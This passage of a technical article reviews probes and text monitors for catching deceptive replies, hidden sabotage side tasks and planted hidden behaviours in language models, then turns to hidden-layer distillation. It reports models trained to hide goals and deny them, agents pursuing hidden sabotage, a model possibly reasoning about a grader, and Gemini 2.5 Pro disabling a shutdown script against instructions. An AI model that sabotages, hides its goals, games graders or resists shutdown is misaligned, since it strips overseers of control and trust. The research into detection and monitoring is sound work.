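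In EleutherAI's text method, the judge first answered the question itself, without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims, without tone or hedging. Finally, it decided whether the reply was honest or deceptive, once with each order of the two options, to cancel any preference for whichever option came first. The table gives AUROC on the competition's two validation datasets, averaged over the three model families.

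| Detector | Iris | Notus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' basic judge | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Organisers' best probe | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| EleutherAI, without internals | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI, with internals | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

Better use of the judge raised the average by 0.168, and access to the internals added only 0.019. Most of that addition probably didn't come from intermediate layers. On every example, the white-box version used the probabilities the suspect model gave to "yes" and "no" when asked whether its reply had been accurate and honest. These probabilities are part of the final output. The method used a linear probe only when the conversation involved tools and the judge had found no factual claims to check.

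EleutherAI limited the probe's role because probes were unreliable on new data. All five linear probes it tested afterwards were significantly reversed on at least one unfamiliar dataset, scoring honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

The competition may have favoured text readers, because many of the lies were false statements about the world that a judge could check from its own knowledge. EleutherAI expects judges to do worse when a model misleads by omission or is much more capable than the judge. Both of EleutherAI's scores are probably somewhat too high, because it tuned its method over many submissions to the same validation sets.

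### Catching sabotage at 1% false positives

Probes did better in a comparison involving AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and using other tools. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood. The dataset is much larger and more varied than the training data of earlier deception probes. In a typical example, an assistant gives a false answer and then says "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately.

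They then gave large open models a legitimate task and, in some runs, also instructed them to pursue a hidden side task. The monitors had to flag every step from the start of the side task onwards. Earlier steps and all steps of honest runs counted as negatives.

After each tool call, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The probe's final score was the difference between its scores for the two answers, which cancels anything in the context that affects both scores equally.

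The probes' best AUROC was 98.7% on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 98.0% on the BashArena tasks, only slightly above the best text monitors' 97.7% and 97.6%. The gap was much wider at a 1% false-positive rate. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3, a large open model that read the transcript.

Some of the conditions favoured the probes. The text monitors didn't see the agent's system prompt. If the instruction to pursue the side task was there, the probe could have picked it up from the hidden states. This can't explain the whole lead, because a probe that detected only the instruction would also raise false alarms before the side task began. On BashArena, the added question mentioned a "hidden side task", since vaguer questions caused too many false positives in long runs. For a fair comparison, a text monitor should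 get the same hint. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol might have been stronger text monitors, but their providers blocked too many of the monitoring requests to test them properly.

The text monitors also didn't see the agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning), where a plan may appear before the agent acts on it. Hollinsworth and colleagues left it out because they expect it to become less useful for monitoring. They cite cases where developers accidentally trained models in ways that put pressure on the chain of thought, and evidence that models can do more and more without writing out their reasoning. If they are right, text monitors will lose one of their best sources. But the main comparison doesn't show that probes beat a monitor that can still read the reasoning.

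### Investigating a model with a hidden behaviour

A monitor looks for a known type of problem, while an auditor may have to discover what is wrong with a model. *AuditBench* tests how well auditors can do this, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle bias towards Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some versions on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on documents that describe it. They then trained every version not to confess to its behaviour.

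The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, used any other tool it had, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded.

The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format, and the investigator read the results. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, none of the three methods improved on chat.

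White-box tools helped only on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had milder training against confession. In that group, success averaged 46.9% across five tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone, but the best black-box tool reached 86.6%. White-box tools made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same mild training against confession. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average.

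A tool can reveal a useful clue and still fail to help the investigator. In one case, the hidden behaviour was writing code that passes only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Other tools distracted the investigator. For example, steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its limited time on these false leads. It also neglected useful tools such as plain text completion, which it never used in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

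Internal tools also helped in some cases. In the easiest group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, sparse autoencoder features raised the investigator's successes from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16. But two of the black-box tools that used a helper model each reached 15 in 16.

These results depend on the design of the tools as well as on what the hidden states contain. In the best black-box tools, the helper model did much of the investigator's work. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles read hidden states from 50 generic prompts, which may never trigger a behaviour that appears only in special situations. A better investigator might also learn more from the same clues.

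In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. A capable language model received the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and had to predict whether the behaviour would change substantially.

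Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve predictions made from the transcript alone. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings didn't help. The tools' outputs changed the predictors' answers, but the misleading outputs cancelled out the useful ones. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour without connecting them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

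Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit. They showed Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the right option, then a final question with the mark beside a wrong one. They tested whether descriptions of the model's hidden states could be used to tell if the mark had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor a better autoencoder improved the result much. They suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. Activation patching and steering might have revealed such causes, but Karvonen and colleagues excluded them because an intervention could come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict.

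### When the transcript leaves the matter open

Denamganaï argues that, in general, a monitor reading hidden states along with the transcript can beat a transcript reader only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. His own test of natural language autoencoders used only claims that the transcript did settle, so it couldn't have shown this advantage even if it exists.

The rule applies to ideal readers, but real readers miss things. In the sabotage experiments, a language model labelled each step by judging whether the action served the main task or the side task, so much of the evidence was in the visible actions. The probes probably did better there because the signal was easier to read from the activations than from the text, and perhaps also because the model had instructions that the text monitors weren't given.

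Comparing two models that give the same denial is a better test of whether a model's internals contain information beyond the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to have a hidden goal and deny it, and the other truthfully denied having that goal. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 99.5%. Across eight models with hidden goals, the AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five, and the lowest was 63%.

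The result could also depend on the context. One model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. The probe's AUROC for the model's denials was 99.7% with business customers and 75% with free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free user. An auditor who tests a model only in its harmless setting could therefore get a reassuring result even from a good probe.

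Even these results don't show that an intermediate layer beats the final output. When the researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, the logits for "yes" and "no" did as well as the probe, with a median AUROC over the eight models of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. The output distribution therefore contained the information that was missing from the transcript.

A reader can also use knowledge that isn't in the transcript. EleutherAI collected 60 questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply, which claimed not to know the answer. Three judges detected the false claims with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Language models learn from similar data, so a judge that knows an answer can guess that Gemma knows it too. Checking only whether the judge could answer each question gave an AUROC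 of about 0.82.

Whether the text is enough to detect a problem therefore depends on the reader. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested models developed in China on politically sensitive questions, and their probes detected false answers with AUROCs of at least 98% in all but the smallest model. They assume that the only available text monitors share the same censorship. But their labels came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged the answers from the text, so a model from another developer can already detect the false answers that way.

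Output confidence can be uninformative too. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested a probe on questions about financial data and found it most valuable among answers the model gave with high confidence. The paper compared the probe with confidence scores, but not with a model that rechecks the text. Such a reader might catch many of the same mistakes, since the probe helped most with computation and sign errors.

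Internal tools have also produced leads in real audits. Bazzani and Mossing describe how Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders while training Claude Opus 4.8. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model was sometimes reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one. Reading the transcript can't confirm or rule this out, so checking it requires an experiment, such as testing whether the model behaves differently when it has reason to expect grading.

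### When there is too much to read

A probe can be worth using even if a text reader is just as accurate, because the probe reuses hidden states that the monitored model already computes, while a text reader has to process the text again. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) shows that if the text reader rereads the whole transcript after each new message, the total reading grows with the square of the number of messages.

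Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash were about as accurate as prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to classify the requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The comparison used an error rate that weighted false alarms most heavily. Both prompted models are from 2025, and a newer one might do better.

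The most accurate system combined the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe's score settled a request if it was very high or very low, and the rest went to Flash. Sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, though the error bars were wide. One such combination beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Combining them is useful because the language model handles unfamiliar inputs better and the probe can screen all the traffic.

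Long inputs were the main difficulty. Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts because training on long ones would have cost over ten times as much. In a long prompt, a probe that averages its score over all tokens can miss a short harmful passage. For example, if ten neighbouring tokens score 5 and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.94 and the prompt looks harmless. Taking the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens gives 5.

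The second method can raise false alarms on long harmless prompts, because one of their many windows may score highly by chance, just as the best of many layers can look good by luck. The threshold therefore needs testing on such prompts. The new designs handled long inputs better, but Kramár and colleagues found that broad generalisation also required varied training data. Their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to the monitor.

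Written descriptions of hidden states don't save computation in the same way, because a language model has to write each one. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging the hidden states of neighbouring tokens. In one test, Qwen invented a result after a tool had failed. Averaging over more tokens made the descriptions more likely to reveal this, as long as the tokens all came from the invented passage. In another test, with models trained to keep a word secret, averaging over more tokens worked less well, because the clue was concentrated at the start of the reply. The right number of tokens depends on what the auditor is looking for, and the auditor may not know that.

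A probe also needs maintenance, because it reads the hidden states of one model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to make probes transferable. They described each example by the angles between its hidden states and those of a few hundred fixed reference examples. A probe trained on these angles can run on another model without new labels, once that model has processed the reference examples.

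On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance, but the loss varied widely. When the probes predicted the correct answers to two-choice questions, AUROC barely changed on MMLU, a general knowledge test (96.2% on the model they were trained on, 95.9% on others), but fell from 89.1% to 72.5% on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. A team that replaces its chatbot can therefore start with the old probe, but it still needs labelled cases from the new model to check whether the probe works.

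## Using hidden states to train a smaller model

Distillation aims to transfer far more between models than the single property a transferred probe carries. A team trains a small student model to imitate a large teacher, so that it can run the student with far less compute. The student usually imitates the teacher's output probabilities, but many researchers have expected it to learn more if it also imitates the teacher's hidden states. In small experiments, students trained this way have often beaten students trained on the output alone. They barely did so in a large experiment where the output-only baseline was carefully tuned.

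### The losses

Ordinary training shows the student a text and lowers the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the student gave to each token that actually came next. Call this loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}$. Logit distillation adds the teacher's whole next-token distribution as a target. Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, write it as

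$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logits}} = \frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_i^T \,\|\, p_i^S\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $p_i^T$ and $p_i^S$ are the teacher's and student's distributions at position $i$. The temperature $\tau$ divides the logits before the softmax. If a teacher gives "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome" the logits 4, 2 and 0 (invented numbers), the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $\tau = 1$, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $\tau = 2$. A higher temperature makes the teacher's ranking of the wrong answers more visible. It also shrinks the gradients, and the factor $\tau^2$ compensates for that. The student usually trains on a mixture:

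$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{logits}}.$$

Hidden-layer matching adds a penalty on the distance between hidden states. For each chosen pair of a student layer $s$ and a teacher layer $t$, the simplest version is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hid}} = \sum_{(s,t)} \big\lVert A_s h_s^S - h_t^T \big\rVert^2 .$$

The two models usually have different widths, so the matrix $A_s$ maps the student's hidden states to the teacher's width. If the student's hidden states have 640 numbers and the teacher's have 2,560, $A_s$ has 2,560 rows and 640 columns. The team trains it along with the student and throws it away afterwards. Mapping from the student to the teacher is safer than the reverse. With a trainable map from the teacher to the student, the loss could fall to zero because the map and the student's hidden states had both become zero.

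A linear map from the student's 640 numbers can reach at most 640 of the teacher's 2,560 dimensions, so the student can't reproduce all of them. Squared error favours the directions with the most variance, which aren't necessarily the useful ones, as the earlier swaps between soccer and rugby showed.

Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, avoid both the map and the squared error. They apply the logit lens to each model's intermediate hidden states, using that model's own output matrix, and compare the resulting distributions $p$ and $q$ with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

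$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{JSD}} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q).$$

The two models must share a vocabulary, and scoring the whole vocabulary at every matched layer slows down training.

### From FitNets to TinyBERT

FitNets (Romero et al., 2015) introduced hidden-layer matching for image networks. The student first learned to predict the teacher's intermediate activations through a small extra network, then learned from the teacher's outputs. Patient-KD (Sun et al., 2019) applied matching to BERT, pairing the student's layers with evenly spaced teacher layers. TinyBERT (Jiao et al., 2020) used the same spacing and also trained the student to copy the teacher's attention patterns. Most later methods merged FitNets' two phases by adding the hidden-layer loss to the other losses.

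A student usually has fewer layers than its teacher, so researchers have to choose which teacher layers to match. Later papers proposed learning the choice during training, or drawing new layers at random after each pass through the data. But Yu, Wen and Mou (2025) point out in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation* that the choice made little difference even in the early papers, changing accuracy by about half a point in Patient-KD and one or two points in TinyBERT.

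### Matching layers in the wrong order

Yu, Wen and Mou then tried pairings that ought to fail. Their teachers had 12 layers (12 in the encoder and 12 in the decoder for text generation), and their main students had three. Forward matching paired the student's layers in order with evenly spaced teacher layers. Reverse matching used the same teacher layers in the opposite order. All-to-one matching paired every student layer with the teacher's middle layer. Random matching shuffled the forward pairs once before training, and its scores are averages over five shuffles. All students also learned from the teacher's outputs.

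The table shows accuracy on MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and SST-2 (classifying the sentiment of film reviews). For English to Romanian translation, it shows BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. "New" students started from random weights, and "copied" students started from copies of some of the teacher's layers.

| Pairing | MNLI, new | MNLI, copied | SST-2, copied | Translation, new | Translation, copied |
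|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 77.4 | 88.7 | 8.0 | 22.4 |
| Forward | 72.5 | 79.7 | 92.3 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| Reverse | 69.3 | 79.2 | 89.6 | 17.2 | 21.6 |
| All-to-one | 74.0 | 79.4 | 91.4 | 17.2 | 21.9 |
| Random | 71.2 | 79.3 | 90.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |

Reverse matching gave new students most of the benefit. The benefit was smaller for students with copied weights, so layer order accounted for a larger share of it. On SST-2, forward matching added 3.6 points and reverse matching added 0.9. In translation, only forward matching did better than no matching. Forward matching was the best pairing for copied students on five of the six tasks. The claim that layer order "hardly matters" is therefore fair for new students but slightly exaggerated for copied ones.

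Matching hidden states didn't always help either. On DART, where the model turns tables of data into sentences, it lowered the new student's BLEU from 38.8 to between 32.6 and 33.9, perhaps because of overfitting. When copied students had nine layers instead of three, matching barely improved their results on MNLI and made their translations slightly worse.

Yu and colleagues explain the similar results by geometry. Take the student's vector $s$ and two teacher vectors $t_1$ and $t_2$, and measure the angle between the directions from $s$ to each of them. The angles were mostly acute, so matching either layer pulls the student roughly the same way. But unrelated vectors would give an acute angle too. If $s$, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are perpendicular and have length 1, then

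$$\frac{(t_1-s)\cdot(t_2-s)}{\lVert t_1-s\rVert\,\lVert t_2-s\rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2} = 0.5,$$

which is an angle of 60 degrees. A positive cosine is therefore weak evidence that the teacher's layers contain similar things. A better test would match the student to a teacher with random weights. If that helped as much, the benefit would have little to do with what the teacher had learned.

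Dhakal and colleagues also found that the choice of layers made little difference with their logit-lens loss. They distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 into a 120-million-parameter version, matching the student's first five layers, its last five before the output, or five spread across the network. On one set of instructions, the student scored 17.9 when trained on logits alone, and 23.8, 23.8 and 24.3 with the three choices of layers. The logit lens often gives meaningless words in early layers, so if the student is learning the teacher's intermediate conclusions, it is odd that matching those layers helps so much.

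Given these results, a team that gets a better student by matching layer 12 can't conclude that layer 12 holds the knowledge the student was missing unless matching other layers helps less. The results don't refute findings that particular layers make particular properties easier to read, because a probe and a student use the hidden states in different ways. Neighbouring layers also share most of the residual stream, so a student may get the same content from several of them.

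### A large test with equal computation

Guigon and colleagues ran the most careful test of matching in pre-training, where a model learns from ordinary text before anyone adapts it to a task. Their teacher was a 34-layer Gemma 3 model with 3.4 billion parameters. The students had 123 million or 735 million parameters and started from random weights. The smaller students trained on up to 108 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web pages, and the larger ones on up to 168 billion.

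The comparison covered two ways of matching the student's middle layer to the teacher's. In the joint version, the student trained on all the losses at once. In the sequential version, which followed FitNets, the lower half of the student first learned to predict the teacher's middle layer, using 1 to 5% of the computing budget, and then the whole student trained on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$. Both versions first scaled the hidden states to a standard length, because the teacher's were much larger than a small Gemma model's.

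Each method got the same amount of computation, not the same number of tokens. Per token, training a student with $N$ parameters in its layers, width $d$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens takes about

$$6N + 6dV$$

arithmetic operations. For the small student, the output layer accounts for about a sixth of that. The first phase of sequential training skips the output layer and half of the other layers, so a token costs only 44% as much as in ordinary training. Joint training costs 2.7% more than logit distillation. These figures leave out the teacher, whose outputs they had already stored.

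They also tuned the baseline, trying three learning rates, two temperatures and two values of $\alpha$ for each student. The best logit distillation run beat training on text alone in all seven evaluations. The next table compares that run with the best runs that used matching. The C4 and WikiText rows show log-perplexity, the average of $-\log p$ on new text, and the other rows show error rates on questions about common sense, science and missing words. Lower is better in every row.

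| Evaluation | 123M, logits only | 123M, joint | 123M, sequential | 735M, logits only | 735M, joint | 735M, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.005 | 3.005 | 3.000 | 2.609 | 2.608 | 2.607 |
| WikiText | 2.984 | 2.938 | 2.875 | 2.406 | 2.438 | 2.422 |
| HellaSwag | 62.2% | 63.0% | 62.6% | 42.8% | 43.0% | 42.6% |
| PIQA | 32.1% | 32.3% | 32.2% | 25.6% | 25.1% | 26.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 50.5% | 50.5% | 51.9% | 40.2% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
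| WinoGrande | 43.3% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 40.7% | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| LAMBADA | 51.3% | 50.5% | 50.7% | 42.3% | 42.5% | 42.8% |

No method is consistently best. For the small student, the C4 losses of 3.005 and 3.000 correspond to perplexities of 20.2 and 20.1. The comparison also slightly favours sequential training because its best result was picked from 24 runs and logit distillation's from only 12, just as a search over layers favours the best layer.

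There is a more regular pattern in the individual runs. Sequential training had a lower C4 log-perplexity than logit distillation with the same settings in 44 of 48 comparisons. It tied in three and lost one by 0.001. The size of the gain depended on the learning rate:

| Peak learning rate | Gain, 123M student | Gain, 735M student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.008 to 0.022 | 0.013 to 0.023 |
| 0.0004 | 0.007 to 0.012 | 0.004 to 0.006 |
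| 0.0016 | −0.001 to 0.007 | 0.000 to 0.002 |

The gain nearly disappears at the highest learning rate, which gave the best logit-only students. Someone who had tested only the lowest rate would have reported a consistent benefit. Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0016 would have helped far more, improving the small student's log-perplexity by 0.476 at one typical setting. Guigon and colleagues suggest that the first phase gives the student a better starting point without changing what it can eventually learn. They did not repeat runs with different random seeds, because pre-training is expensive, and say they cannot claim statistical significance.

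The joint version may have been a weak test. Two vectors of length 1 have a squared distance of at most 4. If the loss averages this over the teacher's 2,560 numbers, as the published formula suggests, it cannot exceed 0.0016, and the weights of 0.05 and 0.1 reduce it to less than 0.0002. The rest of the loss would be over a thousand times larger. That would explain why none of the 48 joint runs differed from the matching logit-only run by more than 0.004 on C4. Guigon and colleagues may have scaled the vectors differently in practice, but it would be worth checking the size of each term when repeating the experiment. The sequential version avoids this problem because its first phase has only one loss.

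### Where matching still seems to help

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. The paper is mainly about DMI-Lib, software that records hidden states while a model runs, and it includes distillation as an example use of the recordings. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, on half of HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a description. Each student consisted of some of this teacher's layers. The table gives accuracy on the other half of HellaSwag.

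| Training | 9 layers | 18 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after removing layers | 26.02% | 26.46% | 41.80% |
| Labels only | 29.53% | 42.99% | 57.20% |
| Teacher's logits | 33.75% | 52.15% | 62.79% |
| Logits and hidden states | 36.18% | 55.14% | 64.75% |

Matching added 2.0 to 3.0 points at every size. Several differences from the experiment by Guigon and colleagues could account for this.

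These students have the same width as the teacher and begin with its weights, so they can match its hidden states without a learned map. Removing layers also gives each remaining layer inputs it wasn't trained on, and a matching loss can train it to produce outputs like its original ones. This may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because in the MNLI results above, students with new weights gained 6 to 11 points from matching and students with copied weights gained only about 2.

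The amount of training may matter more. A HellaSwag student sees a few tens of thousands of examples at most, while the pre-training students saw over a hundred billion tokens. If matching mainly speeds up learning, it should help most when the student is far from the performance it could reach with the teacher's logits. That would fit the larger gains for new students on MNLI, the small gains for nine-layer students, and the pattern across learning rates, but not the failure on DART. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

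The logit-only students might also have caught up with better tuning, such as a higher learning rate or more passes through the data. The DMI-Lib experiment reports no search over learning rates, no repeated runs and no adjustment for computation. A gain of 2 or 3 points at three sizes is unlikely to come from the choice of test questions alone, but it could come from differences in tuning. Checking this would take fairly little computation.

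The results from DistillLens have the same weakness, and also a measurement problem. Dhakal and colleagues fine-tuned their students on about 15,000 instructions and scored the replies with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. The 120-million-parameter student averaged 17.56 with logits alone, 20.38 with squared-error matching and 21.12 with logit-lens matching. The five random seeds changed only how replies were sampled, so they don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

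Higher overlap also didn't mean much better answers. On held-out instructions from the training source, matching raised the student's Rouge-L score from 23.2 to 25.2, closing nearly half of the gap to the teacher's 27.6. When a language model judged the same replies, the student's score rose only from 14.4 to 15.0, while the teacher scored 23.9. The student may have learned the teacher's wording more than its ability.

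Matching hidden states is worth trying for a team that prunes a model and has little data to retrain it. The evidence for using it in long pre-training runs is much weaker.

### A probe as the teacher

Hidden states can also help a student indirectly. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, train a probe on the teacher's hidden states and use the probe's predictions as the student's targets. The student doesn't use the hidden states directly, so the two models can have any architecture. They argue that the teacher's hidden states often contain the right answer, but that it is lost when the teacher has to output an answer letter.

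The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the main student DeBERTa-v3-base, a model with 86 million parameters that classifies text. For each multiple-choice question, Brown and Russell recorded the last token's hidden state at all 28 layers and joined these into one vector of 100,352 numbers. They trained a probe with one hidden layer on these vectors, using the correct answers as labels. The student then minimised

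$$0.7\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{probe}} \,\|\, p_S\big) + 0.3\,\big(-\log p_S(y)\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and the first term uses a temperature of 2. AQuA-RAT contains algebra problems with five options, the two ARC sets contain school science questions, and MMLU covers 57 subjects.

| | AQuA-RAT | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with five worked examples | 44.7% | 89.7% | 96.6% | 71.4% |
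| Probe | 50.3% | 91.2% | 97.2% | 73.5% |
| Student: labels only | 29.3% | 52.3% | 73.5% | 31.8% |
| Student: teacher's logits | 26.6% | 50.9% | 74.4% | 24.5% |
| Student: probe's predictions | 29.4% | 50.1% | 75.1% | 30.7% |

Brown and Russell emphasise that the probe beats the teacher and that their student beats logit distillation by an average of 2.2 points. Both claims match the table. They also write that their method consistently matches or exceeds training on labels alone across all four benchmarks, but this does not match the table. The probe-taught student scored 2.2 points lower than the label-only student on ARC-Challenge and 1.1 points lower on MMLU, and it averaged 46.3% over the four tasks, against 46.7% for labels alone. The label-only student is the baseline that matters, because training the probe already requires the labels.

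On AQuA-RAT, the student scores 0.1 points higher than it does when trained on labels alone. If Brown and Russell used the standard test set of 254 questions, that difference is about a quarter of a question, averaged over five runs.

The probe's lead over the teacher is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only the probe was trained on labels. When Brown and Russell fine-tuned the teacher on the AQuA-RAT training set, its accuracy rose from 44.7% to 52.3%, slightly above the probe's. So the output could express the answers about as well once the teacher was also trained on labels. A better teacher made little difference to the student, which scored 27.8% after learning from the fine-tuned teacher's logits. An 86-million-parameter model may be too small to learn much algebra from 2,000 problems.

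The probe may also have added so little because of how it was trained. The algorithm fits the probe to the training questions, then uses its predictions on those same questions to teach the student. With 100,352 inputs and only 2,000 questions, even a linear probe could fit every label, so the student's targets may have been little more than softened labels. To avoid this, a team can divide the questions into five parts and produce the targets for each part with a probe trained on the other four.

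Even a clear success would not have shown that intermediate layers matter, because the probe read all 28 layers, including the last, and Brown and Russell didn't compare it with a probe on the last layer alone. There is better support for a more modest benefit, which is that the student taught by the probe was less overconfident on AQuA-RAT. It was right 29.4% of the time with an average confidence of 35.5%, while the student taught by the teacher's logits was right 26.6% of the time with a confidence of 48%.

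### A test plan

Suppose the false-premise team wants a small model to screen questions before they reach the chatbot, and plans to train it on the chatbot's hidden states. To find out whether the hidden states help, the team should do the following:

1. Train a student on the labels alone. Try label smoothing too, which moves a little of the target probability from the right answer to the others.
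2. Train a student on the teacher's logits, with a search over learning rate, temperature and $\alpha$. If the hidden-state method uses labels to fit a probe, fine-tune the teacher on the same labels as well.
3. Train a student on the teacher's last hidden state, with the same loss and the same kind of map. Only an improvement over this student is evidence for intermediate layers.
4. Train a student on a randomly initialised teacher's hidden states, to see whether the content of the states matters.
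5. Give every method the same total computation and the same number of settings to try, and choose the settings on validation data.
6. Repeat the best version of each method with several seeds that change both the initial weights and the order of the data.

Five seeds may not be enough to confirm a small gain. In an invented example, matching hidden states beats logit distillation by 0.4, 1.1, −0.2, 0.9 and 0.6 points in five paired runs. The average is 0.56 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.2.

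The team also has to decide what to store. Guigon and colleagues kept only the 128 largest logits for each token, a common practice in industry. With 16 bits for each value and 16 for the token's ID, this takes 512 bytes. A hidden state can't be cut down in this way, and one layer's 2,560 numbers take 5,120 bytes, ten times as much. For 150 billion tokens, roughly the size of C4, the logits need about 77 terabytes and one layer of hidden states about 770. All 34 layers would need 26 petabytes. Probe-KD avoids the problem by storing hidden states for only one token per question. This takes about 400 kilobytes per question, or less than a gigabyte for 2,000 questions.

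Running the teacher during training avoids storing its outputs but takes more computation. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, so the 3.4-billion-parameter teacher needs 6.8 billion operations per token. Training the 123-million-parameter student on that token takes only 0.7 billion. A team that plans to train several students will therefore usually want to store the teacher's outputs.

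Sequential training needs much less storage than matching hidden states throughout training. A first phase that uses 1% of the computing budget covers about 2.3% of the tokens, because each token takes less than half the usual computation. For the small student, which trains on 108 billion tokens, this requires storing about 12 terabytes of hidden states in addition to 55 terabytes of logits. A first phase with 1% of the budget also did almost as well as one with 4 or 5%, so a team that wants to try matching in pre-training can start with 1%.

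## Deciding whether the analysis is worth the effort

It is good practice to start any work on hidden states with a test that uses 1% of the budget. The false-premise team instead built a probe and ran many controls before it looked at the chatbot's own yes-or-no margin. The margin was right on 68% of users' questions, and the probe on 70%. The team could have tested the margin first, because fitting a threshold to it takes an afternoon.

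### A procedure, with the cheap steps first

1. Name a decision that the result could change.
2. Run the cheapest method that uses only the input and the output.
3. Estimate how much room that method leaves for improvement.
4. Run a one-day pilot with one layer and a linear probe.
5. Before doing any more, write down when you will stop.
6. Go on only if the added value survives the controls.

A goal such as "We will show users a warning if we can flag half of the false-premise questions while flagging at most 2% of the sound ones" states both a decision and a pass mark. It also determines which of the five claims the team has to prove, in this case that reading layer 20 improves a task. "We want to understand layer 20" is less useful because it doesn't include a decision. If the team would do the same thing after any likely result, it can skip the analysis.

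Sometimes simpler methods explain a model's behaviour well enough that analysing its hidden states is unnecessary. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes such a case. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a terminal and was warned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, it always complied, so they never looked at the hidden states. Other researchers later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

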